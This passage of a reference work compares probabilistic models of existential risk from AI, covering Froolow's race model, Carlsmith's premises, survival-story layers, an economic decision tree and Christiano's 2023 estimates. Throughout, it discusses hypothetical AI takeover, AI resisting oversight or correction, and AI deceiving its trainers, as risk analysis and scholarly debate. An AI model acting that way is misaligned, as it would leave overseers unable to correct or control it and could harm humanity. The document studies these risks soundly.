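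Froolow credits the idea of giving alignment a date to Apart Research, an AI safety organisation. The post *Safety timelines* describes a London meeting where fourteen people wrote down when they expected AGI. Very few had considered when alignment would be solved, and those who offered a date settled on 2037. The post treats 2037 as the middle of a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten years, then compares the curve with a public forecast for AGI to find the probability that alignment comes first.

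### The three competitors

Froolow compares Carlsmith's argument to a hurdles race with one runner, AI, which destroys humanity if it finishes. Each premise is a hurdle, and the product of the premises' probabilities is the chance that AI clears them all. In reality there are other runners, since a pandemic might wipe out humanity first and a good enough solution to alignment would stop AI from finishing. Froolow's second model therefore estimates how often each runner finishes first.

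In Froolow's model, out-of-control AI has to go through the same steps as in Carlsmith's, except that Froolow assumes AGI will exist by 2070. Froolow also gives each step a duration as well as a probability.

Unrelated catastrophe covers permanent totalitarian government and extinction from causes such as an asteroid or a pandemic. Totalitarianism can arise at any time from the start of the race, but extinction counts only once AGI exists, because the model estimates what happens given that AGI exists. Froolow took the probabilities of totalitarianism and extinction from published estimates by Bryan Caplan and Toby Ord respectively, and thought Caplan's figure looked very low.

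In-control catastrophe also counts as unrelated, but the simulation doesn't give it a separate date. If the AI runner reaches a catastrophe, the simulation makes one random draw, with a fixed probability, to decide whether people caused it on purpose.

The remaining competitor is alignment, defined as a solution so complete that the risk from out-of-control AI drops to zero. Alignment difficulty enters the model twice. First, an AI catastrophe still depends on Carlsmith's alignment probability, which Froolow now reads as the chance that alignment needs any work. Second, the date when alignment is solved covers worlds where it is hard but possible. The parameter *a*, the probability that alignment fails, corresponds to the chance that alignment is hard multiplied by the chance that the solution then arrives too late. Extra time reduces only the chance that the solution is late.

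Each simulation draws its dates at random from survey answers, as *'Dissolving' AI Risk* did with probabilities. In this model, Froolow fixes every probability at its mean, to show that any change in the result comes from the model's structure and not from how it samples probabilities. If a respondent gave no date for alignment, Froolow assumes they thought it impossible, so alignment cannot come first in a simulation that draws that answer.

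### What changes when the dates vary

The median date for catastrophe in the survey was between 2054 and 2057, depending on how Froolow asked the question, and the median for alignment was 2060. In a model that used only the medians, alignment would always arrive three to six years too late. A model structured like Carlsmith's gives a 9.8% risk of out-of-control catastrophe when it uses the survey answers. Letting the dates vary lowers the risk to 6.7%, about a third less. In one passage of the essay, this is described as a 30% *increase* in risk, which is evidently a mistake, because the essay's figures and summary both show a fall.

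Some of the probability removed from AI catastrophe moves to other disasters, such as nuclear war or totalitarian rule, that now happen first. Only the part that moves to alignment makes humanity safer, so Froolow accepts that the fall in AI risk may overstate the improvement.

When the median dates for catastrophe and alignment are close, the chance that alignment comes first depends heavily on how uncertain those dates are. A calculation made for this reference assumes that the catastrophe date follows a bell curve centred on 2055 and that the alignment date independently follows one centred on 2060. Alignment comes first 24% of the time if both curves have a standard deviation of 5 years, and 43% of the time if both have a standard deviation of 20 years. Wide uncertainty also makes the result less sensitive to progress on alignment. Bringing the median alignment date forward to 2050 cuts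 the chance that catastrophe comes first by about two-thirds with the narrow curves, but only by a quarter with the wide ones.

However, drawing the two dates separately can produce simulations in which alignment comes first, even if no respondent predicted that. For example, if one person expects catastrophe in 2040 and alignment in 2045, and another expects catastrophe in 2070 and alignment in 2075, both think alignment will come five years too late. But when each date is drawn separately from their answers, a quarter of the simulations pair the 2070 catastrophe with the 2045 solution, so alignment wins. The estimated risk falls only because the sampling ignores that people who expect one event late tend to expect the other late too.

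Sampling cannot explain all of Froolow's result, because about 20% of respondents put alignment strictly before catastrophe, and a few more gave almost the same date for both. Among those who thought alignment possible within a century, 65% expected it to come first. The gap between 20% and 65% suggests that many respondents gave a very late date for alignment or none at all. The median of 2060 probably describes only the people who gave a date, so it makes the race look closer than the whole group believed.

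Froolow also tested two extreme dates for the arrival of AGI, 2024 and 2070. The later date roughly halves the risk of out-of-control catastrophe because researchers have more time to solve alignment. Each year of delay adds about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome, though Froolow doubts the model is sophisticated enough to support that figure.

Delay helps this much only if alignment research can advance without the systems it is meant to make safe. Thomas Kwa questioned that assumption in a comment on *AI Risk Microdynamics Survey* (Froolow, 2022), the original call for survey responses. Kwa thinks alignment work goes dramatically faster when researchers can experiment on AI systems and have more than one try at a difficult problem. If so, postponing AGI would also postpone part of the solution. If a 46-year delay in AGI also delayed alignment by 46 years, and the time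 from AGI to catastrophe stayed the same, alignment would be no more likely to be solved before catastrophe.

Adding time to a model can increase the risk. TD_Pilditch (2022), in *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration*, estimates a 5.3% risk of catastrophe from loss of control by 2070, if AGI exists by then, rising to 11.2% by 2100. Several inputs become more dangerous each year. For example, the people deploying an AGI become less likely to understand what it can do. Each year's risk is also calculated separately, so success in one year does not reduce the risk in the next. By contrast, Froolow's model includes a way to end the danger permanently, which someone is more likely to find given more time.

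### What counts as solving alignment

The survey asked when a method that provably creates aligned AGI would first be "possible (not necessarily practical / economic)". Kwa objected that nobody is likely to prove much about the relevant systems, and that a solution doesn't require proof. He quoted a much weaker standard from Nate Soares, who counts an AGI as safe if the risk that its deployment kills over a billion people is at most 50%.

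The wording could bias the result in either direction. Researchers might make AGI acceptably safe years before they could prove it safe, in which case the survey's dates are too late and the model overstates misalignment risk. Froolow later thought the definition might have been too strict, and suggested that people could accept a known risk about as large as that of nuclear war. But a provably safe method could also be too expensive for anyone to use. The danger would then be over in the model while companies continued to deploy something cheaper. Carlsmith's premise about relative difficulty is meant to capture this problem.

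### The starting figures and the first essay

The race essay reports that survey respondents put the risk of catastrophe once AI exists at 17.8%, including 9.7% for out-of-control catastrophe. If all the rest is in-control catastrophe, misalignment accounts for 54% of the risk. But *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* gives 18.7% for out-of-control catastrophe alone, apparently from the same survey. Both essays use estimates with no 2070 deadline, which Froolow collected in 2022 from people interested in AI risk.

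The 18.7% already excludes misuse, because one of the survey's six premises rules it out. It is close enough to 17.8% that Froolow might have mistaken the out-of-control risk for the total risk and then removed misuse a second time. The exact numbers do not fit that explanation well, since applying the survey's 62.5% for that premise to 18.7% again would give 11.7%, not 9.7%.

A different choice of average explains the figures better. The 18.7% was calculated using geometric means of odds. With simple means, and misuse removed once, the first essay's survey answers gave 9.7%, the same figure as in the race essay, which also describes its fixed probabilities as means. On this reading, 17.8% is the total before removing misuse, and its similarity to 18.7% is a coincidence.

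However, the sources do not show whether Froolow subtracted misuse twice. Another of Froolow's recalculations multiplied each respondent's own answers before taking a simple mean, and gave 17.3%. This figure is also close to 17.8% and also already excludes misuse. If the 17.8% came from a similar calculation, Froolow did subtract misuse twice. The out-of-control risk should then have started at 17.8%, and the same proportional fall would reduce it to about 12%, nearly double the published 6.7%.

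The 54% share would be the same in either case, because it is the fraction of the model's AI catastrophes that are unintended. It also does not change with the alignment date. As in the first essay, the misuse question comes after alignment, so solving alignment early reduces both kinds of AI catastrophe by the same proportion. When out-of-control risk falls from 9.8% to 6.7%, this structure implies that in-control risk falls from about 8% to 5.5%.

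### What happens after alignment wins

In the model, the other disasters also can't happen once alignment is solved. This doesn't distort the estimate of out-of-control risk, which was the one required for the competition, but it does distort the total risk and the misalignment share.

An example calculated for this reference separates the two effects. Suppose that misaligned AI has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in each year that nothing else has ended the race, and that other AI-related sources have a 0.5% chance. These yearly rates are called hazards. Let *x* be the misalignment hazard, *y* the other-source hazard and *z* the hazard of solving alignment, and write *R* for their sum. Treating each hazard as a continuous rate, the misalignment risk over 50 years is

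*m* = (*x* / *R*) × (1 − e^(−50*R*))

Replacing *x* with *y* gives the probability that another catastrophe comes first. While the race lasts, misalignment is twice as likely to end it as the other sources combined. If alignment stops every source of catastrophe, misalignment accounts for 67% of the total risk, however quickly alignment arrives.

Now suppose that solving alignment removes only the misalignment hazard. People can still misuse AI or fight wars with it, so worlds where alignment came first go on facing the 0.5% hazard for the rest of the 50 years. Other-source risk then increases by

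(*z* / (*x* + *z*)) × ((1 − e^(−50*y*)) − (*y* / *R*) × (1 − e^(−50*R*)))

| Yearly chance of solving alignment | Misalignment risk | Total if alignment ends the race | Misalignment share | Total if other risks continue | Misalignment share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35.2% | 52.8% | 67% | 52.8% | 67% |
| 3% | 19.9% | 29.8% | 67% | 39.0% | 51% |
| 10% | 8.7% | 13.0% | 67% | 29.2% | 30% |

Misalignment risk is the same in both versions, so that column doesn't show the effect of the assumption. If alignment ends the race, raising the yearly chance of solving alignment from 3% to 10% lowers total risk by 17 percentage points, but part of that reduction comes from preventing catastrophes unrelated to misalignment. If the other risks continue, total risk falls by only 10 points. This is slightly less than the fall in misalignment risk, because some of the people whom alignment saves from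 a takeover later suffer another catastrophe.

Ending the race at alignment assumes that an aligned AI would immediately eliminate every other danger. It might reduce some of them, for example by helping to defend against engineered pandemics. But the other hazard might increase if an aligned AI were easier to misuse, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest it could be. If that hazard doubled to 1% a year once alignment was solved, raising the rate at which alignment arrives from 3% to 10% a year would cut misalignment's share of the total risk from 43% to 21%. The total would fall only from 47% to 42%.

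### The limitations Froolow lists

Froolow thinks Carlsmith's model has an advantage over the race model. It is more abstract, so it avoids some assumptions that the race model needs and that may be wrong. One is that alignment research is limited by time. If the real constraint is money or expertise, a later date for AGI might not help. Governments might also respond to AI risk by increasing or cutting funding for alignment, which would move the date in ways that the race model cannot represent.

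The model is also more complicated than Carlsmith's, and Froolow calls its construction extremely inelegant. Modelling textbooks advise against forcing events that change over time into a chain of weighted coin flips, but Froolow did so to stay close to Carlsmith's structure. A simulation built for timed events would be more suitable. Froolow also admits having no expertise in AI risk or survey design, and says some of the survey questions were ambiguous.

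Another limitation is that the model treats alignment as arriving all at once. Froolow tried to include partial successes but was unhappy with the results and switched them off for the main analysis. In a separate experiment, humanity could also win by developing a test that identifies misaligned systems before anyone gives them access to dangerous resources. Governments might then ban unsafe systems while they still could. Adding this possibility moved significant probability from AI catastrophe to alignment, and Froolow guesses that a plausible multi-step model could halve the risk again.

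In comments on the survey, Kwa gives two reasons to expect a smaller gain. People might distrust the test and deploy a misaligned system anyway. A reliable test would also probably require far better tools for understanding AI systems than exist today, and Kwa expects the same line of research to produce solutions to alignment. If so, the arrival dates of the test and the solution would tend to be correlated, and a model that drew them independently would overestimate how much protection the second chance provides.

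## Models that count the ways to survive

Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of the things that must go wrong before AI causes a catastrophe, so humanity survives if any one of them does not happen. Some modellers instead assume that powerful AI will destroy humanity unless something prevents it, then estimate the chance of each thing that might.

If a catastrophe requires three events, the failure of any one of them is a way to survive. A model can therefore count either the required events or the ways to survive, and the risk is the same product. But a modeller who counts ways to survive has to estimate how likely each event is to fail, rather than how likely it is to happen. People who are reluctant to sound confident may then give answers that skew the risk estimate in one direction.

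### Which side has to list its conditions

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares calculates that if an argument has *n* steps and a cautious person gives each one about 50%, the result is close to 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject, or 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between them, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the argument's format. Soares's own estimate showed a milder version of this effect, falling from 77% with three premises to about 69% when he quickly filled in all six.

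Soares is not reassured by Carlsmith's reworded argument that humanity will be fine, because the argument needs only one of several things to go right. Cautious answers about whether each of six things will go right raise the chance of survival towards 63 in 64.

Yudkowsky, who named the multiple-stage fallacy, took his main example from the statistician Nate Silver, who had listed six stages at which Donald Trump's campaign for the 2016 Republican nomination could fail. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), the blogger Jeff Kaufman quotes Yudkowsky as saying that Silver probably judged the later stages using his original view of Trump, when he should have imagined what he would believe after watching Trump win the earlier ones. Yudkowsky's own post, *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, also criticised Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work. Kaufman replied that he had made each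 probability conditional on the earlier stages. Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, so the dispute is about whether people can estimate them well.

Lifland thinks Carlsmith's premises lead readers to picture one particular system or group of systems, and to forget how many developers might build such a system. If ten developers each had an independent 10% chance of releasing a disastrous system, the chance that at least one did so would be 65%. Lifland wants forecasters to ask how humanity could reach a position in which nobody is likely to deploy a misaligned system that takes over, just as players of a strategy board game often aim for positions from which they would probably win.

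Soares gives an example of an argument in which survival needs the long list. Humanity must have at least 20 years to prepare, the alignment problem must be pretty easy, and researchers must take alignment seriously and handle it competently. Cautious estimates of 50%, 75% and 60% give a 22.5% chance of survival. (These are not his own estimates.)

Carlsmith replies that survival does not require all three. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a not very competent research community might still solve the problem if it is easy. *Success without dignity* describes how people might muddle through in this way to very powerful but safe AI, but concedes that readers will easily find ways for the plan to fail and may be right to call it wishful.

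The figures in this paragraph, and any others in this section not attributed to a named author, were calculated for this report. Let *g* be the chance of surviving if at least one of Soares's three conditions fails. The total chance of survival is then 22.5% + 77.5% × *g*. If *g* is zero, the risk of catastrophe is 77.5%. A 95% chance of survival would require *g* to be about 94%.

The two forms also respond differently to alignment difficulty. In Carlsmith's product, the risk would fall to zero if aligned systems were certain not to be much harder to build than misaligned ones. In Soares's example, if muddling through is ruled out, certainty that alignment is easy lowers the risk only from 77.5% to 70%, because there might still be too little time or competence. Someone who thinks survival requires many things to go right can therefore be very worried about AI and still think that easy alignment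 would barely help.

Carlsmith thinks the right number of steps depends on the argument. For example, a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them comes true only if several unlikely events happen. Where one underlying factor links several premises, he would make that factor a premise itself. He doubts that routes outside his six premises contribute more than half of the risk from power-seeking AI.

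He also told Lifland that estimating the chance of a near-optimal future would be too broad, because it would have to cover people misusing aligned systems, mediocre outcomes and risks unrelated to AI. A model that estimates only the chance of full success could not separate misalignment risk from other risks. Elsewhere, Soares left misuse out of his account of what has to go right. He was fairly optimistic that people who had overcome every other obstacle would use AI reasonably.

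### Four survival stories

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne build a model from two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity. Kate Vredenburgh, of the London School of Economics, describes this as reversing the usual reasoning, which starts from humanity's survival. The first premise is false in the first two survival stories below, and the second is false in the other two.

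| Survival story | What saves humanity | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful | AI may learn to improve itself, and millions of human-level systems could be dangerous without superintelligence |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans research towards such AI | Governments disagree about the danger, AI is lucrative, and no competitor wants to stop first |
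| Alignment | AI's goals do not lead it to destroy humanity | AI and people may compete for resources, and AI may resist control |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable systems that aim to destroy humanity | People and tools make mistakes, and AI keeps becoming more capable |

An AI could fit the alignment story without sharing human values, for example if it were interested only in obscure mathematics or left for space without harming anyone. But Cappelen and colleagues doubt that such indifference would last, because companies would go on to build systems they could use.

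Svarc objects in *Defending Alignment* that conflicting goals need not lead to destruction, since countries often have conflicting goals without wiping each other out. In their replies to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that countries deter each other because they have comparable power, while humans might have no way to deter a superintelligence.

The three philosophers count extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and the loss of meaningful human choice as failures to survive. They do not count a future in which AI governs the world but leaves people largely free in their personal lives. They also consider the next few thousand years, while Carlsmith stops at 2070. Their totals are therefore not directly comparable with his.

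The paper calculates the risk by multiplying the probabilities that each layer of protection fails, given that the layers before it have failed. The table gives the paper's examples, with the probability that each layer works. The last two columns change only the probability for the alignment layer.

| Example | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Risk | Risk if alignment is 90% | Risk if alignment is 10% |
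|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.09% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.3% | 1.3% | 11.3% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% | 4.3% | 38.9% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% | 6.0% | 53.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% | 7.3% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's estimate of the probability of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly describe this as a difference in estimates of survival. Those differ only about threefold, at 34% for the pessimist and 99.99% for the strong optimist.

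In every row, lowering the chance of alignment from 90% to 10% multiplies the risk by nine, but the increase in percentage points depends on the other layers. The risk rises by 58 points for the pessimist and by less than a tenth of a point for the strong optimist, who expects a plateau to prevent dangerous AI or oversight to contain it.

The risk is proportional to the chance that alignment fails, so a ten-point change matters more to someone who starts out confident that it will succeed. Lowering the chance of success from 90% to 80% doubles the risk, while lowering it from 20% to 10% raises the risk by only an eighth.

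Cappelen and colleagues use the model to argue that the risk is at least about 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus an 80% chance of saving humanity must still accept a 20% chance that AI becomes extremely powerful. To keep the total risk below 5%, alignment and oversight must together have more than a 75% chance of success. Cappelen and colleagues consider this a demanding level of confidence, given the difficulties they list for each.

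### When oversight fails along with alignment

Cappelen and colleagues first describe the difficulties facing the four stories as structurally independent, but later accept that the difficulties facing alignment and oversight overlap. Fallible people and tools threaten both, and an AI in strategic conflict with humanity would be harder to control.

Their formula can allow for this overlap, because it uses the probability that oversight works given that alignment has failed. But, as with Carlsmith's later premises, the oversight figure may have to change along with the alignment figure. For the moderate optimist, lowering the chance of alignment from 90% to 10% and leaving oversight unchanged raises the risk from 1.3% to 11.3%. If both chances fall from 90% to 10%, the risk rises from 0.25% to 20.3%, an 81-fold increase.

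Oversight also has to keep working for a very long time. If it had a constant 0.1% chance of failing catastrophically each year, it would have a 63% chance of failing within 1,000 years. To have a 50% chance of lasting 3,000 years, it would need an annual failure rate of about 0.02%. Cappelen and colleagues expect the rate to vary, rising whenever AI gains an ability that existing safeguards cannot handle.

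In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) argues that the best way to oversee powerful AI would probably be to use other AI, which would have to be aligned. He divides oversight into methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't, and treats the two as equally likely. Only methods that don't need aligned AI can work if alignment fails, so he halves the moderate optimist's 50% chance that oversight succeeds to 25%. This raises the risk from 6.25% to about 9.4%, which is a 50% increase, though Grossi gives it as roughly 33%.

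He then adds a third kind of method, which depends on a ban. If all three kinds are equally likely, oversight has a one-in-six chance of working after both the ban and alignment have failed, and the total risk is 10.4%. If every workable method needed aligned AI, oversight would add no protection once alignment had failed, and the total risk would be 12.5%.

Grossi's probabilities are not fully consistent. He assumes that aligned AI would guarantee successful oversight, so a 50% chance of alignment should give oversight at least a 50% chance of working, but his division gives it only 25%. The original 50% for oversight was also already conditional on alignment having failed, so someone who had properly considered that case would not need to reduce it. His criticism does apply to anyone who chose 50% because they knew nothing about oversight.

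A layer's failure can also affect the layers after it. In Grossi's example, a frightening accident leads people to attempt a ban, and funding for AI research dries up. Someone builds a powerful AI anyway, mostly by letting it improve itself, and by then methods of control are out of date. The AI might also conclude from the attempted ban that humanity is a threat to it.

Attempting a ban could still be worthwhile. With the moderate optimist's figures, the attempt halves the risk from 12.5% to 6.25% if failure does no harm. The benefit disappears only if a failed attempt lowers the chances that alignment and oversight succeed from 50% to about 29% each.

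### Missing stories and missing causes

Grossi's other criticism relies on the distinction between risk, where the odds are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. Nobody knows whether the four stories cover every way to survive. A modeller could add a fifth layer for unknown stories, but has no good way to choose its probability. Giving it 50% cuts the moderate optimist's risk to 3.1%. Replacing that layer with four separate stories, each with a 50% chance, would cut the risk to 0.4%. Grossi concludes that the model probably cannot produce even a range for the total risk, only a figure that depends on what one assumes about the unknown stories.

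That uncertainty affects the size of the total risk more than its sensitivity to alignment. If an unknown layer works equally often whether alignment is easy or hard, it reduces every total by the same proportion, so doubling the chance that alignment fails still doubles the risk. This is no longer true if the unknown layer's success also depends on alignment.

Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, gives an example of a survival story that the model may leave out. Many superhuman systems might exist, some or all of them misaligned, but none could take over because the others would stop it. People would not need to detect or disable any of them. Dung compares this with human society, where nobody has the power to destroy everyone else and any large group that wanted to do so would struggle to coordinate.

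Dung suggests treating the estimate from the survival stories as an upper bound on the risk, because forecasters may overlook ways to survive, and the estimate from the traditional arguments as a lower bound, because they may overlook ways for AI to cause a catastrophe. If the lower bound came out above the upper one, at least one of the estimates would be wrong.

Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound, but doubt that the bound is far too high. They compare the method to estimating how likely a friend is to come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for staying away. The list might be incomplete, but it would be surprising if the friend stayed away for a reason not on it.

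The three philosophers are also willing to add a story about many competing AIs. In their simplest version, the alignment probability determines humanity's share of resources rather than its chance of survival. Suppose that each superintelligence has a 30% chance of being aligned (an invented figure). If there is only one, humanity has a 30% chance of survival. If there are many and they bargain peacefully, about 30% of them are aligned, so humanity survives with about 30% of the resources. If alignment is harder, people then get fewer resources but don't necessarily die. The philosophers caution that the AIs might fight, that misaligned systems might easily destroy humanity anyway, and that aligned systems might be less capable.

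None of these versions gives a misalignment share, because the model classifies ways to survive, not causes of catastrophe. A technical plateau, for example, would prevent both a terrorist using AI and a rogue AI from destroying humanity, because AI would never become powerful enough. If no plateau occurs, the alignment layer requires that AI's goals keep it from destroying humanity. An AI that obediently helped a terrorist destroy humanity would fail this requirement, but it would count as aligned under the definition used for misalignment risk, because it did what its user wanted.

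Traditional arguments for AI catastrophe usually specify a cause. Dung notes that some concern misaligned AI and others deliberate misuse, and proposes adding up the probabilities of the catastrophes they describe, each conditional on the earlier ones not occurring. That sum could show what share of the risk comes from each cause, whereas the survival stories can only limit the total risk.

### Takeover first, alignment second

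The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a decision tree with three routes to survival and two to catastrophe. Its probabilities are:

- *p*₁, that transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than humans, arrives within a chosen period
- *p*₂, that AI then takes over the most important decisions and humans can no longer intervene
- *p*₃, that the AI in charge is misaligned with long-run human flourishing
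- *p*₄, that an AI which was aligned at first is not corrigible, meaning that it cannot correct its goals when circumstances or human understanding change.

The probability of catastrophe is

*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

The first term covers AI that is misaligned from the start, and the second covers AI that starts with good goals but later causes a disaster. In one of Growiec and Prettner's examples, rapid growth damages the climate and the AI resists changing course.

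Takeover comes before alignment in this tree because the economists expect competition to push people into handing decisions to AI even if it never seizes power. The alignment question matters only after humans have lost control, so raising *p*₃ does not make takeover more likely.

To find how much of the risk comes from AI that was misaligned from the start, divide the first term by the sum of both. The factors *p*₁ and *p*₂ cancel, leaving

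*p*₃ / (*p*₃ + (1 − *p*₃)*p*₄)

| Initial misalignment *p*₃ | Share of initial misalignment, *p*₄ = 10% | Risk after takeover | Share of initial misalignment, *p*₄ = 50% | Risk after takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 14.5% | 10% | 52.5% |
| 20% | 71% | 28% | 33% | 60% |
| 50% | 91% | 55% | 67% | 75% |

With *p*₄ at 10%, raising *p*₃ from 5% to 50% increases the share from 34% to 91%. But evidence that it is hard to give AI good goals may also be evidence that it is hard to keep them good. If *p*₄ also rises from 10% to 50%, the share reaches only 67%, and the risk after takeover rises from 14.5% to 75%.

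These are not misalignment shares in the sense used for the other models, because most of the second term is misalignment risk too. An AI whose goals drift, or which misapplies its goals to new circumstances, is also pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The model's misalignment share is therefore close to 100% whatever the value of *p*₃.

No branch of the tree covers human misuse. If AI does not take over, the tree assigns no existential risk, even though people would then control very powerful systems. Growiec and Prettner say that they leave out misuse and accidents, and that the full risk is therefore higher.

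The economists also choose values for the four probabilities so that the total roughly matches estimates from well-known people. They stress that the values are their own illustrations. Three of their scenarios have totals between 15% and 20%, but these totals change by very different amounts when *p*₃ rises to 80%.

| Scenario | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *p*₃ | *p*₄ | Total | Total if *p*₃ is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
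| Radically Agnostic | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 19% | 23% |
| Machines of Loving Grace | 100% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 27% |
| Grok Will Know Better | 100% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 15% | 66% |

In the third scenario, AI will probably take over but will very probably be aligned, so nearly all of the safety comes from alignment. In the second, much of it comes from humans staying in control. Bad news about alignment would therefore more than quadruple the total risk in the third scenario and raise it by about two-fifths in the second, a difference that the totals alone don't show.

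Leaving misuse out of the second scenario raises misalignment's share of the total risk. If there were a 10% chance of catastrophic misuse given that transformative AI arrives and humans keep control, the total would rise by 7 percentage points to 26.5%, and misalignment's share would fall to 74%. Raising *p*₃ to 80% would then increase that share only to 79%, because the risk from AI that later goes wrong was already large.

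### Two chances to solve alignment

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that building superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. A blogger's review of the book divides alignment into two layers. It lists five things that could prevent extinction and gives each a probability conditional on the earlier ones failing.

| What could prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does | Chance that everything so far has failed |
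|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Alignment works by default | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers solve alignment with better methods | 70% | 8.1% |
| People shut AI down after a near miss | 60% | 3.2% |
| AI cannot kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 2.6% |

"By default" means that methods much like today's, chiefly reinforcement learning from human feedback, would be enough to align even a superintelligence. Each alignment layer has a 30% chance of failing, so the chance that both fail is 9%. If the reviewer had used one layer with a 70% chance of success, the final risk would have been 8.6% instead of 2.6%.

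The second 70% has to apply in a world where current methods would lead to disaster, and alignment is probably harder in that world than the reviewer expected. Some of the reasons for optimism about the second layer, such as shaping an AI's drives through reinforcement learning and training it in many environments, also resemble the methods that failed. Others, such as AI help with alignment research and tools that read an AI's internal states, are more independent of those methods.

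If default failure reduces the chance of solving alignment later to 30%, both layers fail 21% of the time and the final risk is 6.0%. An example with invented numbers shows how evidence could justify such a large drop. Suppose there is a 71% chance that alignment is easy. If it is easy, current methods have a 95% chance of working and better ones have a 90% chance. If it is hard, the chances are 10% and 22%, respectively. Before anyone knows whether alignment is easy, each set of methods has a 70% chance of working. But if current methods fail, the chance that alignment is easy drops from 71% to 12%, and the chance that better methods will work drops to 30%.

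The reviewer's 70% is supposed to include this adjustment already. A critic of the review replied that people who remind themselves to assume the earlier steps have failed may still adjust too little. The reviewer considers the comparison with Trump's campaign misleading, because a candidate who has won the first three stages will very probably win the rest, while misalignment by default still leaves a reasonable chance of solving the problem.

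Yudkowsky and Soares doubt the later layers for their own reasons. They think methods tested on AI too weak to be dangerous may fail on a superintelligence, which people cannot safely experiment on. The reviewer thinks work on weaker systems would largely carry over, particularly if researchers could read and modify those systems as they became more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares also think any AI clumsy enough to cause a survivable disaster would be much less capable than a superintelligence, so the disaster might not persuade governments to stop. The reviewer expects an intermediate stage when AI tries something drastic and fails, and thinks an incident worse than Chernobyl would probably lead to a ban.

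Unlike Cappelen and colleagues, the reviewer also estimates the chance that AI will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways, and puts it at about 8%. The next table keeps that figure fixed and changes the layers that depend on alignment.

| Assumption | Misalignment risk | Total | Misalignment share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's figures | 2.6% | 10.6% | 24% |
| Better methods have a 30% chance | 6.0% | 14.0% | 43% |
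| Better methods and shutdown each have a 30% chance | 10.6% | 18.6% | 57% |
| Neither alignment layer can work | 28.8% | 36.8% | 78% |

By the reviewer's own figures, misaligned AI accounts for about a quarter of the risk. If the failure of alignment by default makes both better methods and a timely shutdown less likely to succeed, misaligned AI becomes the larger source of risk, even though the chance of alignment by default is still 70%.

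## Direct forecasts that divide the risk by source

Some forecasters estimate the probability of each kind of catastrophe directly, without breaking it into premises. Their figures show what share of the risk comes from misalignment. But these forecasts have no separate input for alignment difficulty, so a reader who wants to see how difficulty affects that share has to change the misalignment figure and then decide whether the other figures should change too.

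### Christiano's 2023 breakdown

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback while leading alignment research at OpenAI. People often asked him how likely a really bad outcome from AI was. His answer depended on what they meant, so in 2023 he published a list of best guesses. His broadest estimate was a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

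| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI systems built by humans take over | 15% |
| Those systems don't take over, but smarter ones that they build do | 7% |
| Most humans die for other reasons, such as war or terrorism | 9% |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments | 15% |
| Total | 46% |

By a takeover, Christiano meant that AI systems govern the world and people have failed to make them share human values or care much about helping. That is close to the definition of misalignment risk, so the misalignment share is 22 points out of 46, or 48%. (This share and the other figures in this section that have no named source were calculated for this reference.)

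Christiano also gave a 20% chance that most humans would die within the same ten years, with 11 of the 20 points coming from takeover. Misalignment's share of that risk is 55%, higher than the 48% above, because a smaller part of the risk from other sources involves mass death. He expected about half of takeovers to leave most people alive for at least those ten years, while 15 of the 24 points of risk from other sources involve no mass death.

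How much of the 24 points counts as AI risk is debatable. Christiano expected powerful AI to speed up change in general, and he would not describe people killed by something else during that period as having died "from AI". If only half of the 24 points were AI-related, the misalignment share would be 65%.

He asked readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure, since he might say 33% one day and 66% the next. Only the 15% estimate had much to do with his job. He didn't recommend deferring to that estimate, much less to the others, which make up two-thirds of the total.

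### Changing the takeover figure

Christiano told readers in replies that he found it quite unclear how hard the alignment problem was. He didn't know whether AI systems would learn to deceive their trainers, or whether models trained to answer easy questions honestly would also be honest about hard ones. He had little sympathy for confidence in either direction. But he suggested that someone who was sure takeover was a real problem, and a hard one to fix, could reasonably double his takeover probabilities, which would raise the 22% to 44%.

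Suppose that someone confident that alignment is easy would put the chance of takeover at 5%, and that the chance is 44% if alignment is hard. Christiano's 22% then corresponds to slightly less than even odds that alignment is hard.

The table shows the total and the share under two assumptions about the other risks: that they stay at 24 points, or that their rate in worlds without a takeover stays at 31% (24 points out of 78, from Christiano's figures).

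| AI takeover | Total, other risks fixed | Share, other risks fixed | Total, constant rate | Share, constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29% | 17% | 34% | 15% |
| 22% (Christiano) | 46% | 48% | 46% | 48% |
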